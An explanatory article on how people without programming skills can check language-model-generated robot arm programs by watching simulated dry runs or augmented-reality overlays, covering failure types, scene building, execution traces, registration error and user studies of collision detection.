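# Previewing language-model-generated robot programs in simulation and augmented reality instead of reading the code

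## What does a preview show in place of the code?

A language model can turn a request in ordinary language, such as "put the two cups in the box", into code that moves a robot arm. Where the arm could break something or hurt someone, a person normally has to approve the program first, and that person may never have written code. Instead of reading the code, they can look at a preview, which is any rendering of what the program will make the robot do, shown before the robot moves.

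Most previews are either dry runs or augmented-reality overlays. A dry run executes the program on a simulated robot. The approver watches the simulated arm on a screen, and the run produces an execution trace, a time-stamped record of the robot's states. An augmented-reality overlay adds graphics to the approver's view of the real workspace, seen through a headset or a tablet's camera. The graphics often include a ghost robot, a translucent virtual arm that performs the planned motion among the real objects.

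### Programs and primitives

A generated robot program is ordinary code, usually Python, that operates the robot by calling functions known as primitives. Engineers write the primitives in advance and give the model a list of them, and the model combines them with arithmetic, loops and conditions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that models write for physical machines, sorts primitives into perception (find an object in the camera image, estimate its position), planning (choose a grasp, work out joint angles that bring the gripper to a point) and control (move there, close the gripper).

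*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark and toolkit for this kind of robot control, includes the list of functions given to a model for controlling a two-armed robot. The list has only 21 entries. One moves the robot forward by a metre, another plans and carries out a motion to a given position and orientation, and several only convert between notations for rotations.

Letting the model write the whole program goes back to Code as Policies, which Liang and colleagues published in 2023. Slightly earlier systems such as SayCan had the model pick one ready-made skill at a time from a list. In Code as Policies, the model saw a few examples and then wrote Python that queried perception functions, computed geometry and called control functions. Li and colleagues report that these programs succeeded in 80% of long tasks with unfamiliar instructions and object attributes, compared with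 64% for a planner that wrote its plan in words. A program also fixes in advance when to branch and what to repeat, so an approver can inspect the finished program before the robot moves.

### The cup program

Here is a made-up program for the request about the two cups. Positions are in metres and forces are in newtons. The x and y values locate a point on the table, and z is the height above it.

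```
 1  box  = find_object("box")
 2  cups = find_all_objects("cup")
 3  for cup in cups:
 4      move_to(cup.x, cup.y, cup.z)
 5      close_gripper(force=40)
 6      if gripper_is_empty():
 7          open_gripper()
 8          move_to(cup.x - 0.20, cup.y, 0.02)
 9          move_to(cup.x, cup.y, cup.z)
10          close_gripper(force=40)
11      move_to(box.x, box.y, box.z + 0.30)
12      open_gripper()
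```

Lines 1 and 2 search the camera image for the box and the cups and store their positions under the names "box" and "cups". Line 3 starts a loop that runs the indented lines below it once for each cup. Line 4 moves the gripper to the cup, and line 5 closes the fingers with a force of 40 newtons, about the weight of four kilograms. Line 6 checks whether the gripper is empty, and lines 7 to 10 run only if it is. They open the fingers, move the gripper to a point 20 centimetres to the side of the cup and 2 centimetres above the table, approach the cup again from there, and close the fingers. Line 11 carries the cup to a point above the box, and line 12 releases it.

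The program has three faults. The cups are thin plastic and buckle well below 40 newtons. The perception function returns a position for one cup that is off by a couple of centimetres. Line 8 moves the gripper across the table so low that it will hit anything in its path, possibly the other cup.

Real generated programs are similar to this one but longer. For the task "pick up the red cube", the agent that Fu and colleagues built wrote a check-and-retry program of a little over a hundred lines. The program finds the cube in the camera image again, averages the height of the visible points, and counts the cube as lifted if the average exceeds 0.15 metres. Otherwise it opens the gripper, returns to a home position, looks for the cube again and tries a new grasp. The model chose the 0.15-metre threshold itself. If the gripper were holding the cube ten centimetres up, the program would count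 it as not lifted and drop it.

### What the approver has to judge

The person approving a program must judge whether it does what the request asked for and whether it does so safely. *ChatGPT for Robotics* (Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues, 2023), an early paper from Microsoft, uses the same two criteria. It proposes replacing the engineer "in the loop", who writes and improves the code, with a user "on the loop", possibly without technical training, who talks to the model and judges its output. Engineers define the function library, and a prompt describes the task and the allowed functions. The user then evaluates the code for quality and safety, "either through direct analysis or through simulation", and tells the model what to fix before the code goes onto the robot.

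The literature presents judging a program by watching it run as one of two options, which require very different things of a non-technical user. Neither gives a full answer. The table groups what the person approving the cup program needs to know by where they can find it.

| | In the text | In the motion | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it do what the request asked? | Which objects it looks for; the order of the steps; that it repeats them for every cup | Whether the gripper reaches the reported positions; whether it is over the box when it opens | Whether the cups really stand at the reported positions |
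| Is it safe? | The grip force (40); the height of the retry move (0.02); the condition that triggers the retry | The route between two points; how close the arm comes to the table, the box or a hand | Whether the cup survives 40 newtons |

Line 5 gives the grip force, but a reader can't judge it without knowing the strength of the cup, which the code doesn't state. An animation doesn't help, because the fingers close in the same way at 4 newtons as at 40. The wrong position isn't visible in the code because line 4 contains only names, whose values are set when the program runs. The low sweep is in the code and can also appear in the animation. A reader has to work out from "0.02" that the gripper would skim the table, whereas a viewer would see it at once if the preview includes a retry. A dry run that assumes the camera's positions are correct and succeeds at the first grasp would probably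 show none of the three faults.

Whether the program does what was asked also depends on what the person meant, which may not be written down anywhere. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed episodes from OpenRUA, a coding agent that operates robots. In about a quarter of those episodes, the benchmark's test for success either relied on a condition that the instruction left out or conflicted with the instruction. The person who asked for the cups to go into the box knows whether they should end up standing, which is a reason to have that person watch the preview even if automatic checks also run.

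### Why the text is hard to read

Some of the difficulty is unfamiliarity with code, but experienced programmers would have trouble too. The call "move_to(x, y, z)" gives a destination but no path. Vemprala and colleagues point out that such a function could contain a motion planner, obstacle avoidance and a drone's low-level motor commands. The same line can therefore produce a high arc on one robot and a straight line on another, and nobody can tell which from the program alone.

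Primitives hide other details in the same way. In the list that Fu and colleagues print, the entry for the motion function includes an optional force limit, but the entry for closing the gripper is just "closes gripper". If the cup program had used that function, the 40 would not have appeared in the code. Giving the model lower-level functions exposes such details but makes the code much longer and fills it with geometry. One of the paper's figures shows a single high-level function beside the code a model needed to do the same job with low-level ones. Models also succeed less often with low-level functions, so the short programs they write best are also the ones that leave out the most detail.

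Code that reads almost like English can still mislead. As an example of good prompting, Vemprala and colleagues reproduce a program that ChatGPT wrote for a household robot making an omelette. The program starts by looking up the pan's position and storing it. Later the robot picks up the pan and, according to a comment in the code, places it on the stove. The program then sends the robot back to the stored position to pour in the oil, though the pan is no longer there. The lines are so readable that the mistake is easy to miss. An animation would show the robot pouring oil onto the spot where the pan used to be.

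Watching also lets people object in their own words. In one demonstration by Fu and colleagues, a real robot failed to pick up an apple. The user typed "grasped the apple too high", the model changed the code, and the next attempt worked. This is a single case, and it was not a preview because the arm had already moved. But the user could object without knowing which line of code set the height.

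Chen and Huang (2023) speculated in *Forgetful Large Language Models* that debugging would be especially hard for end users, who would first have to understand the generated code and build a mental model of it. Studies that showed such programs to people come later.

### Which errors the programs contain

The case for watching a preview instead of reading the code depends on which errors the programs tend to contain, and those have changed as the models have improved. Chen and Huang gave one of the first detailed descriptions of these errors. They asked three models of the time (ChatGPT 3.5, Bard and LLaMA-2) to program a robot arm to pick up a measuring cylinder, pour its contents into a beaker and put it back. Each model had ten attempts, and all 30 failed.

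Chen and Huang divided the errors by when they appear. Interpretation errors, such as an undefined function, a missing bracket, a forgotten library or a missing start-up step for the robot's software, stop the code from running. With execution errors, the code runs but does the wrong thing. Some of these were factual, as when a model invented dimensions for the glassware although the prompt supplied them. Others were physical. For example, one program finished pouring, then lowered the cylinder to the beaker and opened the gripper. After Chen and Huang restated the key constraints in the request and added a function for looking up dimensions, the success rates rose to 60% for ChatGPT, 70% for Bard and 40% for LLaMA-2.

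A study of one robot arm, one task and three models now long out of date separated errors that an interpreter reports with a message from errors that surface only when someone observes a bad outcome. Because of the second kind, the study's wish list of tools included one that would let users simulate a program before deployment. The evidence was narrow, but the division has held up. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (2023) makes a similar division for mobile service robots, with a third category. Some programs crash as Python, some attempt an impossible action, such as driving to a room that does not exist, and some run cleanly in the simulator but still fail the task.

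Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) studied a larger sample in *RoboInspector*, running 50 trials for each of 216 combinations of task, instruction and model. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and found four kinds of failure.

- In "Nonsense" failures the output is not runnable code, often because the model added explanatory text. The weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen-turbo, failed mostly in this way.
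- "Disorder" means steps in the wrong sequence, such as opening the gripper before reaching the bin.
- "Infeasible" programs send the arm to a point that the camera can see and the arm cannot reach.
- With "Badpose" the gripper arrives at the right place at the wrong angle and pushes the object aside or damages it.

Asking for the purpose of the action in the instruction reduced Disorder failures, and adding constraints helped with Infeasible ones, but Badpose failures remained. When opening a wine bottle, the gripper regularly reached the cap but usually met it at a bad angle, and the average success rate was 27% even with the most detailed instruction. Reading the code helps less with Badpose than with the other three kinds of failure. The code shows the order of steps, and a careful reader might check a coordinate against the arm's reach, but judging the angle at which a gripper meets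 a bottle cap requires seeing it from a useful viewpoint.

Small models still skip steps. When Fu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to put a red cube on a green one, it computed the right spot above the green cube, moved the empty gripper there and opened it. They call this "step skipping". On the real robot, the model succeeded in 3 of 25 trials before further training and 19 of 25 after. The 2026 benchmark also compared 12 larger and smaller models with human experts. The experts' debugged programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average, and no model matched that when writing a program in one pass from low-level functions.

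Later systems have closed much of this gap. Li and colleagues report that OpenRUA, running on Claude Opus 5, reaches 99.0% on the same benchmark. However, it writes and runs its code piece by piece during the task, with the simulator paused while the model reasons, so there is no complete program to approve beforehand. ACE-CaP-0, another system in their survey, is closer to the cup program because a model develops a program on real robot arms and then freezes it. The frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials over eight tasks. Someone approving programs like these would mostly see good ones and would have to notice the occasional bad one.

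## How is a preview made from a generated program?

Making a preview takes five steps, and software does most of the work. The steps are to build a model of the scene, run the generated program with its calls connected to a simulated robot, solve for the joint angles that produce each motion, record the result as an execution trace, and draw the trace on a screen or over the real workspace. At each step, the software must fill in details the program doesn't specify, such as the shape of a cup or the path of the robot's elbow, and a viewer can't tell these details from the ones the program does specify.

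### Building the scene

A scene model for the cup program needs a robot, a table, a box and two cups. The robot is easy to model because a description file, usually in a format called URDF, lists its links, joints and shapes. The table, box and cups depend on the room. *WorldMirror* (2026), a method for building digital twins from videos of robots at work, sets three requirements for a usable twin. It should keep the look and layout of the real place. The objects that matter to the task should be separate items with their own shape, size, position and physical behaviour. The robot, objects and camera should share one coordinate frame, so that a motion recorded on the real robot replays in the twin without adjustment. The scene is therefore wrong if a recorded grasp of a real cup closes beside the simulated one.

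People can build the scene by hand. Fang, Zieliński and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Waypoint Generation for Collaborative Robots using LLMs and Mixed Reality*, scanned a room with the app Polycam, loaded the scan into the Unity game engine and marked the boundaries of solid objects manually. They also gave the objects meaningful names so that the language model could match a request about a stool to a shape. Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2025), in *ERUPT*, moved this work into a headset, the Meta Quest 3. The user adds simple shapes from a menu at the wrist, stretches them and drags them into place, or loads furniture outlines from the headset's own scan of the room. Each edit goes to MoveIt, a widely used open-source motion planner. This takes about 40 milliseconds for a plain block, but adding a detailed mesh of 20,000 triangles took 1.7 seconds, and the display fell to one frame per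 second at its worst.

A hand-built scene is accurate only while the objects stay where they are, and tracking them removes that limit. *PRogramAR* (Ikeda and Szafir, 2024) used four Vive trackers, small devices whose positions nearby base stations measure, to follow the boxes its robot handled. That works in a laboratory, but a thin plastic cup can't carry a tracker. The usual alternative is the robot's own camera. In *NeoWorld-3* (2026), an arm scans the scene with a camera on its wrist, and software rebuilds the scene as a simulation. Hand-eye calibration, which measures where the camera sits on the arm, then puts the robot and the scene in one coordinate frame. *PerceptTwin* (2026) starts from a three-dimensional map of labelled objects, finds or generates a shape for each one, and places it where the robot perceived it. Nobody has to position objects by hand, but the simulation repeats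 any perception errors, so the misplaced cup in the example would appear exactly where the program expects it.

Scenes can also come from recordings. *RAPID* (2026) needs only a single image with depth. A vision-language model names the objects and estimates their physical properties, and other models complete each object's shape and fit it to the image. *DREAM* (2026) uses a short hand-held video. Video from one camera gives shapes without absolute size, so the software has to align the result with the robot's base before any planning. Only the ground plane, the robot and the movable objects take part in the simulation. The rest is a photographic backdrop, so the simulated arm would pass through a shelf that appears there.

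Coding agents can now build much of the simulation. In *RoboSimStudio*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, running on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, a smartphone video of one robot arm holding a bar while the other wiped a marker stripe off it with a sponge. The agents had no design drawings or calibrated cameras. Working separately, each built a physics simulation in about an hour by estimating the geometry from the video, then changing the scene, running it and checking the result. A person can watch in a browser and adjust stiffness or friction with sliders while the agent works. The agents used robot and material models already in the toolkit, and Chen and colleagues judged the match with reality mostly by eye, so an hour is probably close to a best case.

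Whichever way it is built, a scene goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a cup.

### Running the program against the scene

A dry run leaves the generated program unchanged and replaces only the code behind the primitives. In Fu and colleagues' toolkit, one component executes the program and can be connected to either a physics simulator or a real robot. A single call to a primitive may advance the simulator through many small updates before the next line runs. *RESET* (2026), a method in which a robot improves its programs by practising in simulation, freezes the program after practice, so the real robot runs the same code that ran in the simulator.

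Motion calls are simple to redirect, but calls that return information are harder because the simulation has to produce an answer. For "find_all_objects", engineers could run the real perception software on a rendered picture of the scene, but it is easier to read the cups' positions from the simulator's memory. *CoEnv* (2026), which tests generated programs for several robot arms in a digital twin, gives the program a function of this kind, which returns a named object's position from data that no real robot would have.

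The check "gripper_is_empty()" raises the same problem. A physics simulation can compute the answer from the contact between the fingers and the cup. An animation without forces has no contact to measure, so whoever sets up the preview must write in a fixed answer, and the natural choice is that the gripper holds the cup. Lines 7 to 10 then never run, so the preview never shows the low sweep.

### From a destination to joint angles

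To carry out "move_to", the arm needs an angle for every joint. Forward kinematics, which computes the gripper's position from the joint angles, always has one answer. Inverse kinematics goes the other way and often has several. Take a simplified arm that moves in a vertical plane, with two links of 0.4 metres each, and a cup 0.6 metres from the shoulder. If θ is how far the elbow bends away from straight, the law of cosines gives

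cos θ = (0.6² − 0.4² − 0.4²) / (2 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.125

so the elbow bends by 83 degrees, in one direction or the other. One solution puts the elbow 26 centimetres above the straight line from shoulder to cup. The other puts it 26 centimetres below, which may well be inside the table. The gripper ends up in the same place either way. Real arms with six joints can have up to eight solutions, and arms with seven joints usually have infinitely many.

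A motion planner picks one solution and finds a path to it. Many planners sample candidate paths at random, so running the same line twice can produce two different motions, and it matters whether the robot executes the previewed path or plans a new one. Ngui and colleagues' system sends the previewed path itself to the robot's controller. Fang and colleagues' system sends only waypoints, which are the points the gripper should pass through, and the real arm's control box plans the motion between them. Their simulated arm uses a simplified solver that ignores singularities, which are poses, such as a fully stretched arm, where the gripper can't move in some direction and near which the joints may have to move very fast. Users of that system approve the waypoints, but the real arm may take a route between them that nobody has previewed.

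### The execution trace

Formally, the execution trace is a sequence of states

τ = (s₀, s₁, …, s_N), with s_k = (t_k, q_k, X_k, D_k)

in which each state s_k has four parts:

- t_k is the time stamp.
- q_k lists the angle of every joint.
- X_k lists the position and orientation of every link, which follow from q_k by forward kinematics.
- D_k gives the shortest distance between each pair of links, with zero meaning contact.

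If the table, the box and the cups are counted as extra links, D_k includes them too. The smallest relevant distance in the whole trace is then the closest approach of the run, which a trace check can compare with a safety margin. A physics simulation can add contact forces and the changing positions of objects.

A trace only samples the motion. At 30 states per second, a gripper moving at half a metre per second travels about 17 millimetres between states, and a brief touch during that interval may leave no zero in D_k. The trace also doesn't show which line of the program caused which motion unless the recorder adds that information. Chen and colleagues divide each run by motion command and describe the distance from the target, contacts and slipping for each segment, so that an agent can connect a failure to the action that caused it.

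Converting a trace for display can change it again, and Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues (2026) measured by how much in *ROS2MR*. Their converter reads motion files from ROS 2, the standard open-source framework for robot software. The files contain joint names, angles, times and sometimes joint speeds, and the headset application needs 30 frames per second. If a file includes speeds, the converter fits a cubic curve between the recorded points. Otherwise it draws a straight line, q(t) = (1 − s)q_i + s·q_(i+1), where q_i and q_(i+1) are the joint angles at consecutive recorded points and s is the fraction of the time between them that has passed.

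On an eight-second test motion with 401 recorded points, both methods kept joint errors below a thousandth of a degree. With only five points and no speeds, the error reached 2.4 degrees. An error that size in the base joint of a UR5e, a common arm with a reach of 85 centimetres, would put the outstretched gripper 36 millimetres out of place. When the file included speeds, five points were enough, but the test motion was a cubic curve, which the method reproduces exactly.

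The preview shows the gripper in less detail than the arm. The file format allows only 0 for open and 1 for closed, so it can't record the 40 newtons in line 5. A close command at 0.51 seconds first appeared at 0.533 seconds, and a gripper that closes and reopens between two frames may not seem to move at all. Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues warn against treating the files as equivalent to running the program on the robot's controller.

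### Replay, physics or the maker's own controller

Three kinds of software can produce the motion, and they differ in how much of the real robot they compute.

Kinematic replay moves a model of the robot through the planned joint angles and draws its links at each step. The headset previews in ERUPT and ROS2MR work this way. Replay doesn't simulate forces such as gravity, so the arm follows the plan perfectly, and a cup rises with the gripper only if a rule attaches it. Replay can still reveal collisions as overlaps between shapes, if the scene contains the obstacles.

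A physics simulation computes forces at each small time step and moves the objects accordingly, so a badly held cup can slip. Someone has to supply masses, friction and stiffness, choose a contact model, and decide which objects can move. In the sponge task, a wrong choice about what could move hid a failure. Software improved the wiping program over 14 rounds in simulation, from removing none of the stripe to removing all of it. The improved program then worked on the real robot, except in one run, when the sponge pushed the bar's support aside and lost contact. The simulated support was fixed in place, so no simulated run could have shown this failure. Chen and colleagues gave the agent a video and a description of what had happened. The agent freed the support, and the revised simulation reproduced the tipping. *RAPID* varies the objects' sizes, masses and friction to depend less on any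 single guess, but this variation would not have freed the support.

In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to RobotStudio, the simulation software of the robot maker ABB. The model writes a program in ABB's programming language. Software uploads the program to a virtual controller, which is ABB's control software running on an ordinary computer. It then runs the program and reads back the error log, joint angles, electrical signals and object positions.

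This exposed faults that checks on the text had missed. In one task, a suction gripper had to release boxes of two heights. A release height that suited a 100-millimetre box left the tool's tip 60 millimetres inside a 200-millimetre one, and the box did not come loose. In another task, the arm had to stack 14 of the taller boxes in a pyramid. The first two attempts failed because some targets were out of reach. The third placed six boxes before the controller reported the fifth joint out of range, so someone who had watched only the first few boxes would have approved the program.

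Zhou and colleagues tested a few tasks in one simulated cell, without a physical robot, and they still expect to need an expert for set-up and final supervision. The cup program is in Python, so it would also have to be translated into the robot maker's language before a virtual controller could run it.

| | Kinematic replay | Physics simulation | Virtual controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it computes | Joint angles and link positions over time; overlaps, if the scene contains obstacles | The same, plus forces, friction and the motion of objects | The maker's own motion between points, joint limits, error messages and signals |
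| What it assumes | The arm follows the plan exactly; a grasped object stays in the gripper | The masses, friction and stiffness are right, and so is the choice of what can move | The modelled cell matches the real one, including the tool and its signals |
| What set-up costs | A robot description file and a planned motion | Shapes and physical properties for every object that matters; about an hour for agents in the one task Chen and colleagues report | A program in the maker's language and an expert to model the cell |

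### Drawing the motion over the workspace

A screen can show any of these runs, but an overlay needs a headset, a tablet or a projector. Ikeda and Szafir chose a headset over a tablet because it leaves the user's hands free, lets them look at the workspace from any side, and doesn't restrict their view to a small screen. Projectors don't require the viewer to wear or hold anything, but they draw flat pictures and are hard to move. Still, *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) describes an earlier comparison in which people made fewer errors with projected instructions than with text or a monitor. For the cup program, a projector could draw the path of the retry move on the table but couldn't show its height, which is where the error is.

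Designers also choose what to draw. A ghost robot shows the whole arm's motion and timing, but the viewer has to watch from a useful angle at the right moment. A swept path or volume marks every place the arm will pass through. It stays visible as long as the viewer likes but doesn't show the order of events. Waypoints, which Fang and colleagues draw as red spheres, show only where the gripper will go, so they would not show either of the two elbow positions in the example above. *ReachVox* (2025) cites an 18-person comparison in which people judged when an arm would enter a shared workspace. Participants perceived the volume as safest and turned their heads least when using it. Perceived safety is a weak guide here, because an approver needs to notice the unsafe cases.

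### Registration, and what one degree does

Graphics over a real workspace are only useful if they line up with it. A headset application starts with its own coordinate system, whose origin is wherever the device was when the application opened. The robot's software measures from a different origin, such as the robot's base. Hoang, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *ARviz*, an open platform for showing robot data in Microsoft's HoloLens 2, connect the two with a printed QR code at a known position. The calculation multiplies three transformations, each consisting of a shift and a rotation:

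T(headset world ← robot) = T(headset world ← headset) × T(headset ← marker) × T(marker ← robot)

The headset tracks its own position and orientation in the room, and uses its camera to locate the marker relative to itself. Someone has to measure the robot base's position and orientation relative to the marker in advance. An error in any of these measurements displaces all the graphics. *Referencing between a Head-Mounted Device and Robotic Manipulators* (2019) lists other methods, including dragging the virtual robot over the real one by eye, or clicking on the robot's base in the headset's map of the room.

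If the headset's direction is off by one degree and the viewer stands 1.5 metres from the arm, the ghost robot appears about 1.5 metres × tan 1° ≈ 26 millimetres from where it should be. In the cup program, the retry move passes 20 millimetres above the table. If the error shifts the ghost down, its gripper seems to sink 6 millimetres into the table, although the real gripper won't touch it. If the error shifts the ghost up, its gripper seems to pass 46 millimetres above the table and clear a jar lid 40 millimetres high that the real gripper will hit.

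The registration error also makes the misplaced cup harder to notice. The ghost moves among the real cups, so a viewer could in principle see its fingers close beside that cup. But they miss by only a couple of centimetres, about the size of the error, and a viewer used to a slightly displaced ghost will probably blame the headset.

An angular error of one degree is realistic. *Semi-Automatic Infrared Calibration for Augmented Reality Systems in Surgery* (2024) reports average errors of 2.0 millimetres and 1.12 degrees for a HoloLens 2 calibrated to a surgical robot's tracking system. At 1.5 metres, the angular error alone would add 29 millimetres. When the angular error comes from the marker, the shift depends on the distance from the marker to the ghost. With a marker half a metre from the cups, one degree shifts the ghost by only 9 millimetres, so placing the marker close to the work makes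 the preview more accurate.

Alignment by hand can be less accurate. In *Multicenter Assessment of Augmented Reality Registration Methods for Image-guided Interventions* (2020), people using a HoloLens 2 placed virtual models over a flat grid to within 10 millimetres on average. *Reflective-AR Display* (2019) reports an average error of 30 millimetres for aligning a virtual robot arm with a real one through the first HoloLens. A virtual mirror that showed the arm from a second side reduced the error to 16.5 millimetres.

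*Opportunities and Limitations of Mixed Reality Holograms in Industrial Robotics* (2020) found that marker tracking slowed the first HoloLens from 60 to 40 frames per second and made the graphics unstable, especially during fast movements. Newer headsets are faster, and ERUPT held about 110 frames per second on a Quest 3 while it planned and previewed motions. The headset's own map of the room doesn't provide a precise scene either, at least on the first HoloLens. In one test in *What the HoloLens Maps Is Your Workspace* (2020), a quarter of the mapped points were off by more than 3.6 centimetres, more than the clearance of the retry move.

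### Four systems and their evidence

The four systems below start from different inputs, and only one of them starts from a language model.

| System | Input | What the viewer sees | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRogramAR (Ikeda and Szafir) | If-then rules and zones that the user places in the room; tracked boxes | A ghost of a Fetch robot acting out a rule, through a HoloLens 2 | 17 users, with no comparison group |
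| Fang and colleagues | A spoken request and a scanned scene; a language model writes code that generates waypoints | Red spheres in a HoloLens 2 | One pick-and-place demonstration on a real arm; no user study |
| ERUPT (Ngui and colleagues) | Start and goal poses that the user sets by dragging a virtual arm; obstacles | A ghost robot following the planned path, through a Quest 3 | Frame rate and delay; demonstrations on real robots; no user study |
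| ROS2MR (Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues) | A file of joint angles and times | A virtual arm replaying the file, through a Quest 3 or an Apple Vision Pro | Conversion accuracy; no user study and no real robot |

ROS2MR could in principle play the trace of any generated program, since the file does not record where the motion came from. Kavousian, Tesic and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics*, propose a complete system in which factory workers describe a task in words and gestures, see the resulting program as an overlay and correct it there. So far it is a concept without a demonstrator. SHRIMP and MARCER, which also pair language models with overlays, are discussed later with their user studies.

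Of the four, only PRogramAR has user data. Its users write rules such as "if Box 1 is in Zone 1, move Box 1 to Zone 2", and can ask for a simulation of a rule before the robot moves. While the real arm works, the ghost runs through the same action at twice the speed. Ikeda and Szafir recruited 20 people. Three had to stop because of technical problems, and the results of an 83-year-old were analysed separately because that participant did a modified version of the tasks. Half of the remaining 16 had never programmed. After a five-minute tutorial, 11 of the 16 finished the first of three box-moving tasks within the time limit, 10 the second and 11 the third. They gave the system an average of 78 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

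When the motion planner found no path, the system had no motion to simulate, so users saw an error message above the robot's head. The message attributed the failure to either a zone that was too far away or a position too close to other boxes. Four participants struggled to work out what was wrong, and one of them eventually noticed that a zone had moved by accident. Ikeda and Szafir suggest animating the failed motion and highlighting the collision.

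Seven of the 16 participants said the simulation made them more confident in their rules. Eleven no longer felt they needed it after the first task. The study included no deliberately faulty rules, so it can't show whether the simulation would have helped participants catch one.

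## Do people spot bad robot motions better when they can see them in advance?

Unlike the PRogramAR study, an older experiment gave people faults to catch. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) showed 32 people a set of arm motions and asked them to pick out the ones that would hit blocks on a table. They did this better with a headset overlay than with a monitor, which was hardly better than watching the real arm. Even with the overlay, they misjudged about a quarter of the motions.

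### Fourteen motions over a table of blocks

The participants were novices aged 20 to 55, and the robot was a Baxter, a two-armed research robot. Each motion took an arm from the same starting point to the same end point across a table covered in blocks. The blocks hid one another, so nobody could see them all from one place. Participants labelled all 14 motions three times, once with each of three interfaces, with the motions in a random order each time.

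- With the headset, a HoloLens drew a series of blue virtual arms over the real table to mark the arm's positions along its path. Participants could walk around the table to look.
- With the monitor, the same blue arms appeared beside a three-dimensional model of the robot. The blocks appeared as a point cloud, a mass of dots recorded by a depth camera near the robot. Participants turned the view with a mouse and keyboard.
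- With no preview, participants watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

| | Headset overlay | Monitor | No preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of motions judged correctly | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity, d′ (explained below) | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Seconds per motion | 11.95 | 19.39 | not comparable |
| Agreement with "I felt I could accurately predict collisions" (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 3.38 | 4.06 |
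| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 35 | 42 | 37 |

The headset's lead in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the interfaces worked equally well, was 0.001 against the monitor and below 0.001 against no preview. The monitor's lead over no preview was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.065 for accuracy and 0.42 for d′).

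The paper's abstract reports a 16% gain in accuracy over the monitor, but this is a relative gain. The absolute gain is 10 percentage points, or between one and two more correct answers out of 14. The abstract also reports a 62% decrease in time, but the average fell from 19.39 to 11.95 seconds, a decrease of 38%. The headset time is 62% of the monitor time, which is probably where the figure came from. The decrease is still statistically significant (p < 0.001).

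The comparison with no preview is weaker than the comparison between the two previews. Rosen and colleagues alternated the order of the headset and the monitor, but the no-preview condition always came first. Participants had already watched the real arm attempt the same 14 motions before they saw any preview, so practice may explain part of the improvement. They could also take their time with a preview, whereas with the stop button they had to decide before the arm arrived.

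The monitor result is weaker evidence about dry runs in general than it seems. A single fixed camera captured the blocks, so the picture probably had gaps where one block hid another, and participants complained that moving the view with the mouse was cumbersome. A simulated scene with complete blocks might have worked better. The headset also had faults, since it drew virtual arms in front of real blocks when the arms should have been behind them, and some participants noticed registration errors.

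### What a d′ of 1.79 means for an approver

Accuracy alone can mislead. If most motions in a test are harmless, someone who always answers "no collision" scores well without looking. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. It starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of colliding motions that the viewer labels as colliding. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless motions that the viewer also labels as colliding. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between them on a transformed scale:

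d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone who flags 84% of the colliding motions and 16% of the harmless ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. Someone who flags 90% of both has a d′ of 0, because they can't tell them apart. Perfect scores would give infinite values, so Rosen and colleagues applied a standard correction.

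The theory assumes that every motion leaves the viewer with some impression of danger, and that colliding motions look more dangerous on average, by d′ standard deviations. The viewer answers "collision" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. An unbiased viewer puts the threshold midway between the two averages. The hit rate is then Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position back into a rate. For the average headset user,

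Φ(1.79 / 2) = Φ(0.895) ≈ 0.81

so this viewer catches 81% of colliding motions and passes the other 19%, or about one in five. The viewer also rejects 19% of the harmless motions. With the monitor's d′ of 0.94, an unbiased viewer would pass 32% of colliding motions, and with no preview 34%.

Even these figures are slightly too high. The model predicts 81% correct answers with the headset, but participants got 76%. Some probably leaned towards one answer, and they differed a lot in skill. The standard deviation of d′ with the headset was 0.88, so a participant one standard deviation below the average had a d′ of 0.91, about the same as the average monitor user.

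A cautious approver can catch more collisions by lowering the threshold for rejecting a motion. With a d′ of 1.79, catching 95% of colliding motions would mean also rejecting 44% of the harmless ones, or 76% with the monitor. Rosen and colleagues treated false alarms as the more serious mistake, because needless stops slow down a person and a robot working together. Someone approving a program before it runs would usually rather put up with false alarms than break something, but not if that means sending nearly half of the good motions back for correction.

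### What else an overlay can show

Rosen and colleagues drew only the arm's path. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers and identifies 172 signals that robots used to tell people about their upcoming movements. It calls these signals intents and sorts them into four types.

| Type of intent | Number | Example from the review | What it could be in the cup program |
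|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 93 | The planned path of an arm, drawn in a headset | A ghost robot making the low retry move |
| State | 39 | Highlights around the objects that the robot has detected | An outline of each cup where the program expects it |
| Instruction | 27 | A request to press a lift button so that the robot can go on | A request to clear the table beside the cup |
| Attention | 13 | A sound before the robot does something | A tone before the retry starts |

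Just over half of the signals went to people the review calls observers, who supervise the robot and have to step in if something goes wrong. Approvers are observers too, although most observers watch a robot that is already working. Only 12 of the 172 signals described how the robot perceived the objects around it, even though that information would expose one of the cup program's faults, the wrong position for one of the cups.

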